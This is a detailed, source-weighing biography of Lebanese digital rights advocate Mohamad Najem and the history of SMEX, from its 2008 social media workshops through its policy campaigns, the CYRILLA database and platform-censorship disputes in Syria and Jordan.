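# Mohamad Najem, co-founder and executive director of SMEX in Beirut

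## From the 2006 war to a social media training group, 2006–2010

Mohamad Najem is a Lebanese digital rights advocate and the executive director of SMEX, a Beirut non-profit that began in 2008 as Social Media Exchange and now goes by its acronym. SMEX researches internet law, monitors the policies of governments and technology companies, and works on online safety across West Asia and North Africa, according to its *Who we are* page. It also runs a Digital Safety Helpdesk and Bread&Net, an annual gathering on technology and human rights that drew more than 550 people to Beirut in October 2025, according to SMEX (2026). TIME featured Najem among the top activists in the Arab region in January 2021, according to the Wilson Center's *Mohamad Najem*.

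Najem defines digital rights broadly. He told Hannun (2023), managing editor at the Middle East Research and Information Project (MERIP), that the term used to mean copyright but over the previous decade had come to cover everything between human rights and online space. "It's human rights, digitally," he said. He includes freedom of expression, privacy, surveillance, the role of technology companies and content moderation, which is the companies' practice of removing or restricting what users post. Both local law and the companies' behavior therefore affect what happens to a person online. Najem arrived at this definition after 2008, when SMEX was mostly teaching charities how to blog.

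### The 2006 war

Israel and Hezbollah fought a 33-day war in Lebanon in July and August 2006. Najem was working in hotel management at the time and was a self-described "techie" who liked trying new online tools. He told Hannun that he left the job during the war and went to south Lebanon, where he comes from, to volunteer with aid groups. One of them repaired village water towers and handed out water tanks, because bombing had left many parts of the south short of water.

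In *Mohamad Najem*, an early biographical note on the site of the Dutch arts centre Mediamatic, Najem recalled also working as a translator and fixer (a local who finds contacts and sets up interviews) for online and citizen journalists who came to cover the aftermath. One of the journalists he worked with was Jessica Dheere, a former magazine editor from New York who had come to Lebanon that year to report independently. He interpreted for her interviews with victims of cluster bombs, which scatter small bomblets, some of which lie unexploded until somebody touches them. The two later married, and they ran SMEX together for years.

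In the Mediamatic note, Najem described blogs as "a primary way to get news about the war". He told the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of internet rights groups, in an interview that blogs had been critical in getting word out about civilian casualties. In *Three things about Mohamad Najem*, a self-introduction for fellow trainers, Najem (2011) again dated his interest in social media to the war's aftermath.

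Others also wrote about the wartime blogs. In *The spirit and the letter*, a University of Cape Town thesis, Awerbuck (2008) studied how the unpaid civilians at the core of the Lebanese blogosphere turned personal trauma into a public narrative as the fighting went on. Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and translators, reported in 2009 that some of the wartime bloggers had never blogged before, and singled out the activist Zena El-Khalil and the blog Beirut Update. In *City Blogging in Beirut*, the media scholar Henry Jenkins (2006) shared an email from a former student, Rania Khalaf, who was following the war from abroad while her family was in Lebanon. Khalaf wrote that people on both sides were blogging, and that she was most struck by the work of the artists among them, whose images were travelling round the world.

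Khalaf may have been a fairly typical reader. Internet connections in Lebanon were slow and expensive. Some users still relied on dial-up in late 2007, and HuffPost put the country's internet costs among the highest in the world. None of these accounts includes readership figures, but the blogs probably did more to inform people outside Lebanon than people in the villages where Najem was helping to repair water towers. Their novelty was that uncensored, first-hand accounts reached foreign readers within hours.

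### How the idea came about

Najem told APC that four things led to SMEX. One was the war as people had seen it online. Then, in 2007, the American University of Beirut asked Dheere to help lead a workshop on digital journalism. HuffPost's report on a five-day course there late that year gives an idea of what the workshop involved. Dheere and a second trainer, Karina Rodriguez, taught reporters from Lebanon, Saudi Arabia and Iraq writing for the web, audio and video editing, podcasting and online ethics. The class published daily on its own blogs, and the Dutch Embassy sponsored the course. Several participants asked for a more advanced course afterwards, so there was some demand for this training before SMEX existed.

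Dheere was also studying online for a master's degree in media studies at the New School in New York, and in the autumn of 2007 took "Collaboration in Networked Spaces", a class on the sociology and potential of social media. In February 2008 a donor approached Dheere about funding a series of social media workshops, something "no one was doing at the time", as Najem put it. The name Social Media Exchange came a little later.

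Najem did not name the donor. The best candidate is the Office of Transition Initiatives (OTI), the arm of the US government's aid agency, USAID, that works in countries in political crisis. When SMEX announced its second project in May 2009, it described the project as "also funded by" OTI, which means OTI had paid for the 2008 work too. The way OTI found partners also fits the story. It had opened a Lebanon programme in September 2007 through the contractor Chemonics, and its staff looked for partners themselves and never published an open call for proposals, according to Pursue, Ltd.'s *Lebanon Civic and Civic Support Initiatives Final Evaluation* (2012). Grants ranged from $4,000 to $250,000 and averaged $77,000. SMEX's announcement did not give the size of its grant.

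*SMEX who they are and what's their mission?* (2011), a Lebanese blog post that reprints SMEX's description of itself, dates the founding to May 2008. That month Hezbollah and its ally Amal fought Sunni and Druze forces in Beirut and elsewhere, and OTI rewrote its goals in Lebanon, dropping dialogue between religious communities as a strategic aim and turning to local trouble spots. This probably explains why a blogging and Facebook course offered a year later was labeled peacebuilding.

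Biographies differ over who founded the organisation. New America's *Jessica Dheere*, a profile from the Washington think tank, calls Dheere "the founder, former executive director, and board member" of SMEX. GISWatch's *Jessica Dheere*, an author profile for a series of reports on the information society, calls her "co-founder and co-director". Najem's Mediamatic note describes him as a co-founder along with his wife, and DW Akademie, the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also calls him a co-founder. In February 2011, Dheere described him as "the other co-founder of SMEXbeirut" on the trainers' blog where Najem introduced himself.

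In its posts from the summer of 2008, SMEX called Najem a project coordinator rather than a co-founder, and he says the workshop, the class and the donor's request all came through Dheere. But a project coordinator in a tiny start-up can also be a founder, and a biography's description of Dheere as "the founder" does not rule out others. The record supports both descriptions of her, and neither she nor Najem seems to have disputed the other's part in founding SMEX.

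### The workshops of 2008

The first pilot took place in June 2008 in a conference room of the Safir Heliopolitan Hotel in Beirut. Representatives of various NGOs spent a day on "Web 2.0", then the term for sites whose users supply the content. They learned to set up a blog, an RSS feed (a subscription to a site's updates) and a social bookmarking page, where people save links in public for others to find. SMEX called the day "a great success". A second seminar followed on 24 June for a dozen or so staff of the aid agency Catholic Relief Services, who asked many challenging questions. SMEX's *June 24* (2008) lists a few, including who owns the internet and how it compromises security, and notes that the SMEX team left with homework.

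At the end of July the team taught more than 20 NGO workers in Baalbek, in the Bekaa valley, despite several blackouts, a slow connection and a private generator that kept cutting out. Two of the trainers spoke in Arabic, and two interpreters translated Dheere's presentations on social media and on case studies of its use in conflict resolution. In its account of the day, SMEX credits the session on RSS and bookmarking to a "Mohamed". This is very probably Najem, since HuffPost reported that a "Mohammad Najm" taught the same subjects that summer at another American University of Beirut workshop. Dheere was lead trainer there too. That workshop was for ten journalists, and the German Heinrich Böll Foundation paid for it.

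The main programme opened in August at RootSpace, a shared space in the Saifi district of Beirut. SMEX planned four one-day tutorials, each to run four times between August and October:

- blogging, from writing a strategy to measuring traffic
- search engine optimisation and online fundraising
- online collaboration, with wikis and shared project sites
- Facebook activism

Two five-day courses in October were to cover audio and video for advocacy, with a finished piece online by the last day. Participants had to bring a problem from their own organisation to work on, and they contacted Najem to get a place.

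Moustafa Ghaddar taught the first blogging day on 20 August. SMEX wrote the next day that the class planned a blog in the morning, soon published a first post, and spent the rest of the day on Google Analytics and on registering with Technorati, then a leading directory of blogs. Five days later, about 18 men and women "of all ages" started a two-day course in Bint Jbeil, a southern town close to the Israeli border, according to SMEX (2008). Two years after the war, Najem's group was teaching blogging in the part of the country where he had gone to volunteer.

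By the following spring, SMEX (2009) listed eight places where it had given its presentations, including Saida, Sour and Jbeil. The team had translated DigiActive's *Introduction to Facebook Activism* into Arabic and written its own guide to Facebook Pages for non-profits. It also acknowledged that it had not yet achieved some of its aims from the previous summer.

### Training trainers, 2009

The 2008 tour attracted more interest than a handful of people could serve. In *Process Notes* (2009), published that May, SMEX was unusually frank about this for an organisation that relied on grants. It wrote that "we suffered from a lack of depth", with too few trainers to teach everything and too little time to sit down with each group and work out whether social media would help them.

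SMEX responded with a free course to train people who would train others. It lasted ten weeks, mostly online, with four field sessions on photography, audio and video production, and mapping. Participants were to form teams and start teaching by the midpoint. SMEX also planned a competition, open to civil society and community groups, for ideas on using social media for peacebuilding and youth work. The trainers would coach at least five winners in turning their ideas into full proposals, which could then go to OTI or another donor.

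About 65 people applied for 25 places. Roughly 60 percent were women, applicants were aged 17 to 53, and a few applied from as far away as Iraq and Dubai. They included photographers, audio engineers, social workers, web developers and a drama teacher whose students had become keener since they began shooting small films. One applicant was already teaching women to blog and use Facebook, and planned to teach them the new material too. SMEX recruited through a jobs site, university careers offices, OTI's field officers and partners such as Women in Technology-Lebanon, which posted the call in April. On the application form, SMEX put little weight on degrees or CVs and asked people what they wanted to do, an approach it borrowed from an activists' camp that the Tactical Technology Collective held in India that February.

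It is harder to establish how well the course worked. One participant started a blog on youth activism as a course project and, in *Thanks SMEX for all your efforts* (2009), hoped to find a team to share it with. Years later Dheere told APC that many former trainees held communications jobs in local or international civil society organisations, but gave no number. Pursue, Ltd. looked at OTI's Lebanon programme as a whole and found that participants had gained skills and confidence, but it had more trouble tracing effects beyond that. The same is probably true of SMEX's part of the programme, because the posts record who applied and what they were to learn, but hardly anything about what the trainees' organisations did differently a year later.

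### Arabic material and registration

Language was a problem from the start, as the interpreters in Baalbek show, and SMEX kept translating guides and handouts. Its best-known translation effort was Tasharuk ("collaborate"), a website launched in September 2013 that gathered Arabic training resources on some two dozen subjects, from blogging and mapping to privacy and internet governance. SMEX explained in Beiruting's *Social Media Exchange Launches Tasharuk.net* (2013) that people around the region had kept asking for such material. Global Voices shared the site with its readers in *Arabic Language Resources for Social Media Activists* (2014).

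Najem complained more about the quality of Arabic content online than the quantity. "Most of the content out there is bad quality or translated," he said in Wamda's *Beirut's SMEX launches an aggregator to support Arabic content online* (2013). SMEX had itself translated a lot of material, however. When asked why the group collected material instead of writing its own, Najem said it preferred to equip other people to produce it, as it had in its 2009 course. He planned two or three seminars to do this. He also hoped for partnerships with funders, who in the team's experience spent little of their digital budgets on Arabic content.

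SMEX registered in 2010 as Lebanese NGO no. 165, according to its Idealist profile, *Social Media Exchange Assoc*, and applied to governments and private bodies for grants. It was still running workshops, including one early that year for young Lebanese who wanted to use social media to find a job. But the profile also lists a website supporting a draft law on access to information and a successful campaign against a bill on electronic transactions. SMEX's turn to law and policy began with these two projects.

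## From training to digital rights, 2010–2019

Dheere told APC that SMEX shifted its focus to digital rights and policy after the Arab revolutions and the 2010 draft laws for the online sphere. Najem gave Hannun a similar account, adding that activists needed support online as threats to the internet grew. In *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, recalls that only a handful of groups in the region did such work in 2011, including SMEX.

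The Lebanese bill came first. SMEX was campaigning against it in June 2010, six months before the uprisings began in Tunisia.

### The e-transactions bill

Lebanon had been working since 2004 on a law for electronic signatures, contracts and payments. Business people wanted one because the country had no accepted standards for trading online. By June 2010 the bill had grown to about 200 articles, according to SMEX, and a parliamentary committee had just voted on it without allowing comment. The full parliament was due to vote on 15 June.

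Most of the trouble lay in the plan for a new regulator, the Electronic Signature and Services Authority (ESSA). The most detailed outside reading is CPJ's *Lebanon's parliament must revise repressive tech bill* (2010), from the Committee to Protect Journalists in New York, which objected to these provisions:

- Article 70 freed ESSA from the checks that apply to other state bodies.
- Article 82 let it inspect any information or computer system related to operations, including those holding private data.
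- Article 84 let its inspectors copy any document and gave them access to all software and data.
- Articles 92 and 93 required anyone providing online services to get a licence from ESSA, on vague criteria and with no appeal against a refusal.

SMEX's *ACT NOW* (2010), an appeal published the day before the vote, used stronger terms, telling readers that Article 82 allowed "warrantless search and seizure" and that the government could take company and personal assets without cause. The wording that CPJ quoted covers inspection and access, so the claim about seizing assets may have gone beyond the text. But CPJ agreed with SMEX's main point that the bill gave a new agency very wide powers and gave the people it regulated no way to challenge them. OpenNet Initiative's *Stop This Law* also repeated bloggers' speculation that telecom companies were behind the bill because they wanted to get rid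 of Skype.

### #stopthislaw

Gabriel Deek, secretary general of Lebanon's Professional Computer Association, started the campaign. He had a Facebook page, a blog and a Twitter account, and had already attacked the bill on television, but according to SMEX he lacked online reach and had less than a week to build it. On Sunday 13 June, ten people met, heard Deek explain the bill's worst articles, and agreed on a 36-hour email and phone campaign. They asked MPs only to postpone the vote until the public had reviewed the bill.

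SMEX had spent two years teaching charities to run campaigns like this. On the Monday it sent an email in Arabic and English for people to copy and forward, and asked them to call their MP and post on MPs' Facebook pages. Maya Zankoul drew a cartoon and the designer Naeema Zarif made a flyer. Deek and others went to see deputies from across the political spectrum. The newspaper Al Akhbar described the bill as a new security regime, according to HuffPost's *Journos, Press Freedom Activists Decry Lebanon's Draft ICT Law*.

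The vote did not take place. SMEX reported that parliament had postponed it for a month and sent the bill back to committee. CPJ confirmed the delay and attributed it to the civil society campaign. SMEX counted 20 blog posts, 594 tweets and 625 Facebook likes from the campaign. Global Voices' *Lebanon* (2010) repeated those figures, but SMEX is their only source.

These are small numbers, and the visits to deputies probably had more effect. The campaign's backers included the software industry's association and the Mount Lebanon chamber of commerce, and politicians had reasons to listen to their members. SMEX had also said in its appeal that many deputies were already rallying against the bill. It listed two mistakes it had made, which were not asking supporters to report what they did and not naming the allied organisations from the start.

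Najem spoke for SMEX, telling CPJ, "We want some kind of supervision over this regulatory body." CPJ described him as SMEX's director. Later biographies give him a larger part. His author page at Global Voices lists #stopthislaw among campaigns that he "initiated and contributed to". "Contributed" is accurate, but SMEX itself called Deek the initiator at the time, and *"Stop This Law" Campaign* (Hamoui, 2010) called Deek the campaign's founder.

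### What became of the bill

Moawad and Qiblawi's *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Internet?* calls the postponement "indefinite", while SMEX and CPJ both reported that it was for one month. The bill was back on parliament's agenda for 3 August 2011, when the Professional Computer Association opposed it again, according to Lebanon Businessnews' *Electronic regulations unwanted* (2011). It returned with amendments in October 2012. SMEX's *E-Transactions Law Back with New Amendments* (2012) says the group had "succeeded to remove it from the voting process" two years earlier. Dheere later told APC, without naming a bill, that SMEX had "stopped flawed legislation from passing". If she meant this one, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that SMEX helped to delay it.

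Parliament enacted the law in its sessions of 24 and 25 September 2018, according to Byblos Bank's *Government issues details of law on electronic transactions and personal data*. The Council of Europe gives the official date of Law No. 81 as 10 October 2018. Najem told DW Akademie that the law "gained approval in 2019" after 15 years of back and forth. It was approved a few months earlier than he said, but the error does not affect his complaint that the law's ideas dated from 2004.

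SMEX kept following the draft law, and *Building Trust*, its 2017 report on surveillance and privacy in Lebanon, compared the draft with directives from ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia. The final text disappointed the group. By then its main worry was the chapter on personal data, which it criticized in *An "Ugly" New Data Protection Law in Lebanon*. Anyone who wants to process personal data must notify the Ministry of Economy and Trade unless exempt, but SMEX wanted an independent authority such as those in France and Tunisia. The interior and defence ministries can license the processing of data on state security, a term the law doesn't define. The law also gives people no right to withdraw consent and doesn't require anyone to tell them when their data leaks. Citing an unnamed source, SMEX added that the economy ministry had hired no one to run the system.

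Deek, who had started the 2010 campaign, was happier with the law. By 2018 he chaired the Internet Society's Lebanon chapter, and he said the law brought Lebanon's e-transaction rules into line with other countries', according to Lebanon Businessnews' *e-transaction law approved*. He and SMEX had agreed in 2010 that ESSA was dangerous, but his sector needed legal certainty for online business, while SMEX had come to judge such laws mainly by how well they protected users. SMEX compared this law with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which did not exist when the drafting began.

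### Najem's priorities as co-director

Najem set out his agenda in the interview he and Dheere gave APC when SMEX joined its network. The interview is undated, but Najem mentioned that SMEX was refining the method behind its collection of Arab laws. GISWatch's *A methodology for mapping the emerging legal landscapes for human rights* (2017) dates that work to between August 2016 and July 2017, so the interview very probably took place then.

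He first wanted a clearer picture of what each regime was doing and how regimes learned from one another, which he thought would mean following Arab League meetings more closely. He worried about cybercrime and anti-terrorism laws, which governments were using against online speech. Surveillance had become easier and cheaper, and he said advocates needed to know which technologies their governments used and what happened to the data e-government schemes collected. He also wanted oversight of companies. SMEX was then assessing mobile operators' terms of service with a method from Ranking Digital Rights, a US research programme that scores technology and telecom companies on how they treat users' rights.

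His last priority, public attitudes, was the one a campaign like #stopthislaw could do least about. After so much conflict, he said, too many people were willing to accept censorship and unlimited surveillance in the hope of security. He thought censorship and surveillance were more likely to cause further conflict, but admitted this was "a hard sell". SMEX stayed in Lebanon partly because it could criticise the government there and host activists who could not criticise their own governments at home.

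Najem had already written about much of this for Global Voices, including website blocking in Lebanon, an order to cut off the internet in five Iraqi provinces, and the Lebanese authorities' regular violations of Law 140, which protects the privacy of electronic communications. SMEX's work had also shifted towards digital rights. Its posts from 2016 show that it launched an investigation into electronic surveillance, joined a campaign against internet shutdowns and took part in a regional school on internet governance that year. It also continued its training work by relaunching Tasharuk.

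SMEX's accounts of its impact in these years are harder to check, and it is the only source for two successes it claimed. Dheere told APC about a consumer boycott of Lebanon's telecom operators, for which SMEX had gathered third-party evidence on prices and service. She said the boycott succeeded and that the campaigners used SMEX's data in a meeting with the telecom minister. She also cited an unnamed observer who thought SMEX had changed the public debate. In May 2018, SMEX announced that iTunes had yielded to a petition from SMEX and the Lebanese band Al-Rahel Al-Kabir.

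### CYRILLA

CYRILLA, short for Cyberrights Research Initiative and Localized Legal Almanac, is a free database of legislation and court decisions affecting people's rights online. It grew out of an earlier SMEX collection, the Arab Digital Rights Datasets. Many of the laws had existed only on paper or behind a paywall, and collecting them makes it possible to see how governments copy from one another.

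Najem told Hannun that work on it started in 2012, but according to the GISWatch chapter on SMEX's research method, it began in 2013 with two projects. One gathered internet-related laws from six Arab countries with support from the Dutch development organisation Hivos. The other, a report for the Doha Centre for Media Freedom, reviewed the rules for online media in all 22 Arab League states. SMEX released the first dataset in September 2015, with 142 laws from 20 states.

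In the more ambitious second round, SMEX interviewed more than a dozen users, wrote a working definition of digital rights, and hired twelve legal researchers to search each country's law under five headings. One heading was "other laws", because governments also punish speech with laws that do not mention it, as Tunisia had done with drug laws. Three researchers dropped out, and another disclosed late in the research that they could not read Arabic. SMEX had still collected about 240 laws by July 2017, although it found court decisions for only six countries.

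The site that hosted the data was about to close, so SMEX turned to HURIDOCS, a non-profit that builds databases for human rights groups. They showed a prototype to more than 30 lawyers, researchers and activists in Geneva in December 2017. According to APC, by 2019 the database held over 500 documents from the Arab League countries, counting translations, drafts and individual provisions. At a session on the project that year, the panellists said they were still working out how to maintain it.

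Researchers outside SMEX used its work. *Unshackling Expression*, a GISWatch report on laws that criminalise online speech in Asia, acknowledges adapting SMEX's method. SMEX says that *The Crime of Speech*, a 2016 EFF report on Arab speech laws, also relied heavily on its data. This is better evidence of influence than the boycott or the iTunes petition, though it shows influence on researchers rather than governments.

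Accounts differ on who founded CYRILLA and when. In the TIME profile *A Decade After the Arab Spring*, Hincks (2021) calls it Najem's largest initiative and dates its launch to 2019. New America (2020) credits Dheere with founding it during a 2018–19 fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Most of the dates refer to different stages. An older description by CYRILLA puts the database's launch in late 2017, with four partners from Latin America, Africa and Asia joining in 2018. CYRILLA's current *About Us* dates the CYRILLA Collaborative, the group of organisations now behind the database, to 2019. New America's claim is therefore too broad, since SMEX had the database running before Dheere's fellowship. The narrower claim in its separate profile of her, that she "launched the CYRILLA Collaborative" as a fellow, fits these dates.

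Credit for the platform is hard to divide between Najem and Dheere. Dheere published the research method, presented the project in Geneva and spoke to HURIDOCS on its behalf. Najem described the datasets to APC as joint work, but the accounts of how SMEX built them do not mention any specific task he did. It was fair to associate him with the platform, since SMEX manages it and he was running SMEX by the time TIME profiled him. But calling it his initiative leaves out Dheere, who seems to have done more of the design.

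### Networks and the Open Technology Fund

Dheere said the application to join APC had been "a bit daunting" and that SMEX kept putting it off. Najem said that after SMEX joined, he found it hard to know where to jump in because other members had been talking to each other for so long.

On 20 November 2017, SMEX joined the Global Network Initiative, in which civil society groups and technology companies work together on free expression and privacy. In the initiative's *Civil Society Organizations from the Middle East and Latin America* (2017), Dheere said groups like SMEX could deal with companies in the initiative "on an equal basis". That appealed to an organisation whose director wanted more oversight of corporate data practices, but membership does not show that any company changed what it did.

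Najem also sat on the Advisory Council of the Open Technology Fund, a US government-funded organisation that supports tools against censorship and surveillance. The fund's *Former Advisory Council* lists him as SMEX's "Advocacy and Policy Director", without dates of service. That job title suggests that he joined the council before he took over SMEX. His profile at the fund describes him as bringing people together to push for sound internet governance in the Arab region.

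### Blocked websites and Grindr, 2019

By the time of the DW Akademie interview in 2019, SMEX had held its first Bread&Net, and Najem was talking about going to court. He said Lebanon blocked around 50 websites, compared with more than 500 in Egypt. About 20 of the sites blocked in Lebanon advertised escorts. The others included gambling sites, some Israeli sites and a pornography site. The telecommunications ministry carried out the blocking, but some of the decisions seemed to come from the public prosecutor. SMEX was updating its list of blocked sites to find out where to challenge the decisions.

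SMEX was also lobbying to unblock Grindr, a dating app used mostly by gay men. Najem hoped to work with law firms or build a legal team to contest such blocks, and SMEX was preparing a website to record violations of free expression. SMEX sent people to parliamentary committee sessions to give its opinion, a chance the groups behind #stopthislaw did not have in 2010.

Najem blamed both the law and social habits for weak privacy in Lebanon. He said Law 81 did not cover metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when) or protect people's data from the state, and that he had seen "bad practices" by the security agencies. He also described Lebanon as a small, patriarchal country where neighbours know everything about each other and children share a room. SMEX wanted to change social attitudes to privacy as well, but he offered no evidence that it had yet done so.

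### The change of leadership

Najem and Dheere ran SMEX together for most of the decade, under varying titles. APC called them co-directors, while Najem appeared on Global Voices as advocacy director. The Global Network Initiative called Dheere executive director in November 2017, and a month later SMEX called her "Executive Co-Director".

Dheere was still executive director in July 2018, when Anastasia V quoted her in *Mapping digital rights law* (2018), written for HURIDOCS. In September 2019 she became the first deputy director of Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), whose method SMEX had been using on mobile operators. *RDR welcomes new team members* (2019) describes her as SMEX's former executive director. Najem therefore most likely became sole executive director between July 2018 and September 2019, possibly around the start of Dheere's Harvard fellowship, though no announcement gives the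 exact date.

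## Executive director and international recognition, 2019–2021

In a January 2021 profile for TIME, Hincks described two 2020 disputes over protest footage that show how Najem's job had changed. In Syria, Facebook took down videos of a demonstration because of a company's copyright claims. In Jordan, Facebook's live video stopped working while teachers were protesting.

### The Sweida videos

In June 2020, people in Sweida, a mostly Druze city in southwest Syria, protested against the Assad government, which was rare in government-held territory. State media ignored the protests, so activists' Facebook videos mattered more than usual. Facebook then told several people who had uploaded footage that it belonged to Yala Media Network, a London-registered company few of them had heard of. Facebook took down some videos, stopped others from circulating and blocked some at upload, according to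 Middle East Eye's *REVEALED*.

Yala was an unlikely owner. Middle East Eye found that Yala's London address was a mailbox service and that the company mostly published skits and songs, some by performers who had publicly backed Assad. A man who identified himself as Bassel, the chief executive, suggested that one of Yala's partners might have made the claims. He said the company acted as a broker and took in more than 1,000 videos a day, but its YouTube channels held fewer than 100.

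Government supporters had previously got opposition posts removed by reporting them as "graphic", according to the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC). A copyright claim was simpler, because Facebook could take a video down without notice and the uploader then had limited time to dispute the claim. Rayan Maarouf, who edits the local news platform Suwayda 24, told Middle East Eye that his team had appealed four or five times during the protests. Many others did not know they could appeal.

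Hincks does not name the company in the TIME profile, but the details match Yala. SMEX looked into the case and learned that an unnamed seller in the region had sold the company a licence to the videos. SMEX then spoke to Facebook, which withdrew the company's copyright privileges and made such licences harder for others to buy. "Facebook responded, and we fixed that problem," Najem said, but he thought the companies should have caught it themselves.

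The licence is puzzling, since local activists and journalists had shot the videos and it is hard to see what a third party had to sell. Perhaps Yala had actually bought access to Facebook's tools for copyright owners, which can match and block uploads automatically. That would explain the blocked uploads and how Facebook could restrict later purchases, but Hincks describes the licence differently.

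Others besides SMEX also pressed Facebook. Zaman al-Wasl's *Facebook lifts block on videos documenting Sweida's protests* credits Ahmad Primo, director of the Syrian fact-checking group Verify-Sy, with getting three videos unblocked by reporting the problem to Facebook. Another activist, Al-Jabri, said in *How Regimes Exploited the Social Media Revolution* that several activists and NGOs had needed more than a month to undo the damage, though he placed the protests in neighbouring Daraa. These accounts are compatible with SMEX's involvement, since Primo may have got videos back while SMEX dealt with the company's ability to make claims. However, the TIME profile is the only evidence for SMEX's part. It dates SMEX's work to June, but activists were still reporting new removals in July, so the full fix probably came later.

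The tactic came back in 2023 and again in March 2025, after Assad had fallen, according to *A New Wave of a Suspicious Digital Campaign Targeting Syrian Content* (Primo, 2025). In 2025 the people making the claims posed as the Syrian information ministry and a radio station, and their targets included a video of a beautification project in Aleppo. The ministry said they had used a fake email address. Facebook had apparently dealt with one abuser in 2020 without closing the loophole. SMEX's direct line to the companies has also become less useful. In *Women, minorities, and human rights defenders among the most targeted online* (2025), SMEX reported slower replies from platforms and fewer satisfactory outcomes that year.

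### Facebook Live in Jordan

On 25 July 2020 Jordanian authorities stormed 13 branches of the teachers' union and arrested 13 board members, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Targeting of teachers' union spark protests coupled with violations on press freedom* (2021). The government had promised teachers a 50 percent raise and then frozen public sector pay. Protests followed across the country, and Human Rights Watch found that police had used force to clear mostly peaceful crowds. Police also beat journalists, and videos of the beatings had just begun to circulate when Facebook Live failed, according to Hincks.

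People at a protest cannot easily tell whether a live stream has failed because Facebook switched it off, the state blocked it, or the crowd overloaded the network. The censorship-measurement project OONI had faced the same problem during earlier anti-austerity protests in Jordan. According to OONI's *Jordan*, residents said live video worked when nobody was protesting, and the researchers began by checking whether congestion was to blame.

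The evidence was clearer in 2020, when the monitoring group NetBlocks collected 5,000 measurements from 100 observation points and found that several internet providers were restricting Facebook's video servers on 29 July. The service returned some hours later, then failed again on 3, 4 and 5 August and on other protest evenings that month. People could get around the restriction with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, so Facebook's own service was still running. NetBlocks reported in *Facebook Live streams restricted in Jordan during Teachers' Syndicate protests* (2020) that neither the authorities nor the operators had presented a court order or other legal basis.

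The measurements cannot show who gave the order. But Hincks's conclusion that the government was responsible is well supported, because several competing companies restricted the same feature on protest evenings while a state gag order kept local media from covering the events. SMEX's contribution is less clear, since the profile does not describe any investigation by SMEX in Jordan and NetBlocks published its first findings the same day.

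### Najem's argument about the platforms

Najem told Hincks that "the companies who boosted free expression in our region" were now "throttling and censoring" much of the content that challenged those in power. He blamed this partly on neglect, noting that Facebook had no head of policy for the region until 2014. He also objected to Facebook, Google and Twitter having their regional headquarters in the United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy that suppresses dissent at home and abroad. Najem said a "Saudi mole" had worked inside Twitter in Silicon Valley for years, and he thought Saudi Arabia or the UAE could place one in Dubai much more easily.

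SMEX and scores of other groups made the complaint about moderation in an open letter in December 2020, ten years after the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire. WITNESS's *Open Letter to Facebook, Twitter, and YouTube* blames the platforms' policies and moderation procedures for silencing critical voices. In June 2020, for example, Facebook removed more than 60 accounts belonging to Tunisian activists, journalists and musicians. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* describes how investigators also lose possible evidence of war crimes when platforms take content down.

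Not every activist would accept Najem's starting point. In The World's *Arab uprisings* (2020), a Libyan living in Canada said he detested the idea that social media had fuelled the revolts. "You didn't teach me how to protest," he said of Silicon Valley. He also ranked the dangers differently, saying people posting in Arabic worried about being killed rather than "canceled".

The companies mostly attribute wrongful removals to error and scale. In June 2020 YouTube restored 17 videos to the account of a user named Razzouk after the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about them. A spokesman said that with so many videos on the site, "sometimes we make the wrong call", according to the Taipei Times (2020). Arab News' *Facebook wrongfully suppressed Palestinians during May violence, says HRW* reported that Facebook admitted errors after removing Palestinian posts in May 2021, but that Human Rights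 Watch said it had not adequately explained them. Twitter told The World that it was still improving its policies and technology, while Facebook did not respond.

In November 2018, users accused Twitter's Dubai staff of exposing a missing Saudi journalist, Turki al-Jasser, though nobody had verified the accusation. Twitter replied that it had no policy enforcement teams in the Middle East and North Africa, and that only a small group of trained employees could see sensitive account data, wherever they worked. Lovin Dubai's *Twitter Has Denied That Its Dubai Office Breached User Privacy* (2018) reproduces the statement. If the statement was accurate and still held in 2021, Dubai staff did not decide which tweets to remove.

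In August 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Online activists at risk of hacking, imprisonment and death* (2022). The verdict supports Najem's claim that Saudi Arabia had someone inside the company. But Najem said the mole was in California, so moving Twitter's regional office out of Dubai would not have prevented that breach.

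Najem gave TIME no example of a Gulf office removing a post or handing over a user's data. Neither of the profile's two main cases is an example, since the Syrian case exposed a poorly guarded copyright process and the Jordanian government acted without Facebook. His point about the UAE is reasonable as a claim about risk. MERIP's *Regional Authoritarians Target the Twittersphere* (2019) argues that governments in the region could not, at least in theory, control moderation on foreign platforms, whereas China could compel a domestic company to censor. But if a foreign platform has staff in a country, the government there can put pressure on them.

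The law professor Ramy Abdu had made the same argument in a Middle East Eye opinion piece, *Facebook and Twitter can't uphold standards with offices in repressive Middle East*, which backed calls for companies to keep their offices out of repressive countries. Abdu cited the economist Nasser bin Ghaith, whom the UAE arrested over critical tweets. But the arrest came the day before Twitter opened its office there, so it shows how the UAE treats critics rather than anything the office did.

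In May 2026, SMEX and 11 other organisations protested after Meta, Facebook's parent company, restricted accounts at the request of the Saudi and UAE governments. Meta cited local law and said it had considered the human rights implications. The groups asked Meta to explain what role, if any, its Gulf offices had played, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

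Najem still hoped to challenge governments in court and told Hincks that building such cases would be CYRILLA's second phase. SMEX moved towards this by setting up a legal unit shortly before the summer of 2021, when the law student Amre Metwally joined it for two months, according to the *2021 HRP Summer Fellow Reflection* from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Program.

### TIME, Stanford and other recognition

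The TIME article of 12 January 2021 profiled five people a decade after the Arab uprisings:

- Lara Sabra, a student politician in Lebanon
- Ali Mnif, who worked on a law to help start-ups in Tunisia
- Nada Majdalani, the Palestinian director of an environmental group
- Najem
- Shaimaa, a running coach who had lived in a camp for displaced people in Iraq

Najem's speaker biography at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, says TIME featured him "as one of the top activists in the Arab region", but TIME did not rank the activists it featured or call them the region's leading ones. His biography for the 2022 re:publica conference is identical, so he or SMEX probably supplied the text. The range of ages and causes suggests that TIME was looking for variety rather than trying to measure influence. His selection was still notable, since the magazine had a great many activists to choose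 from.

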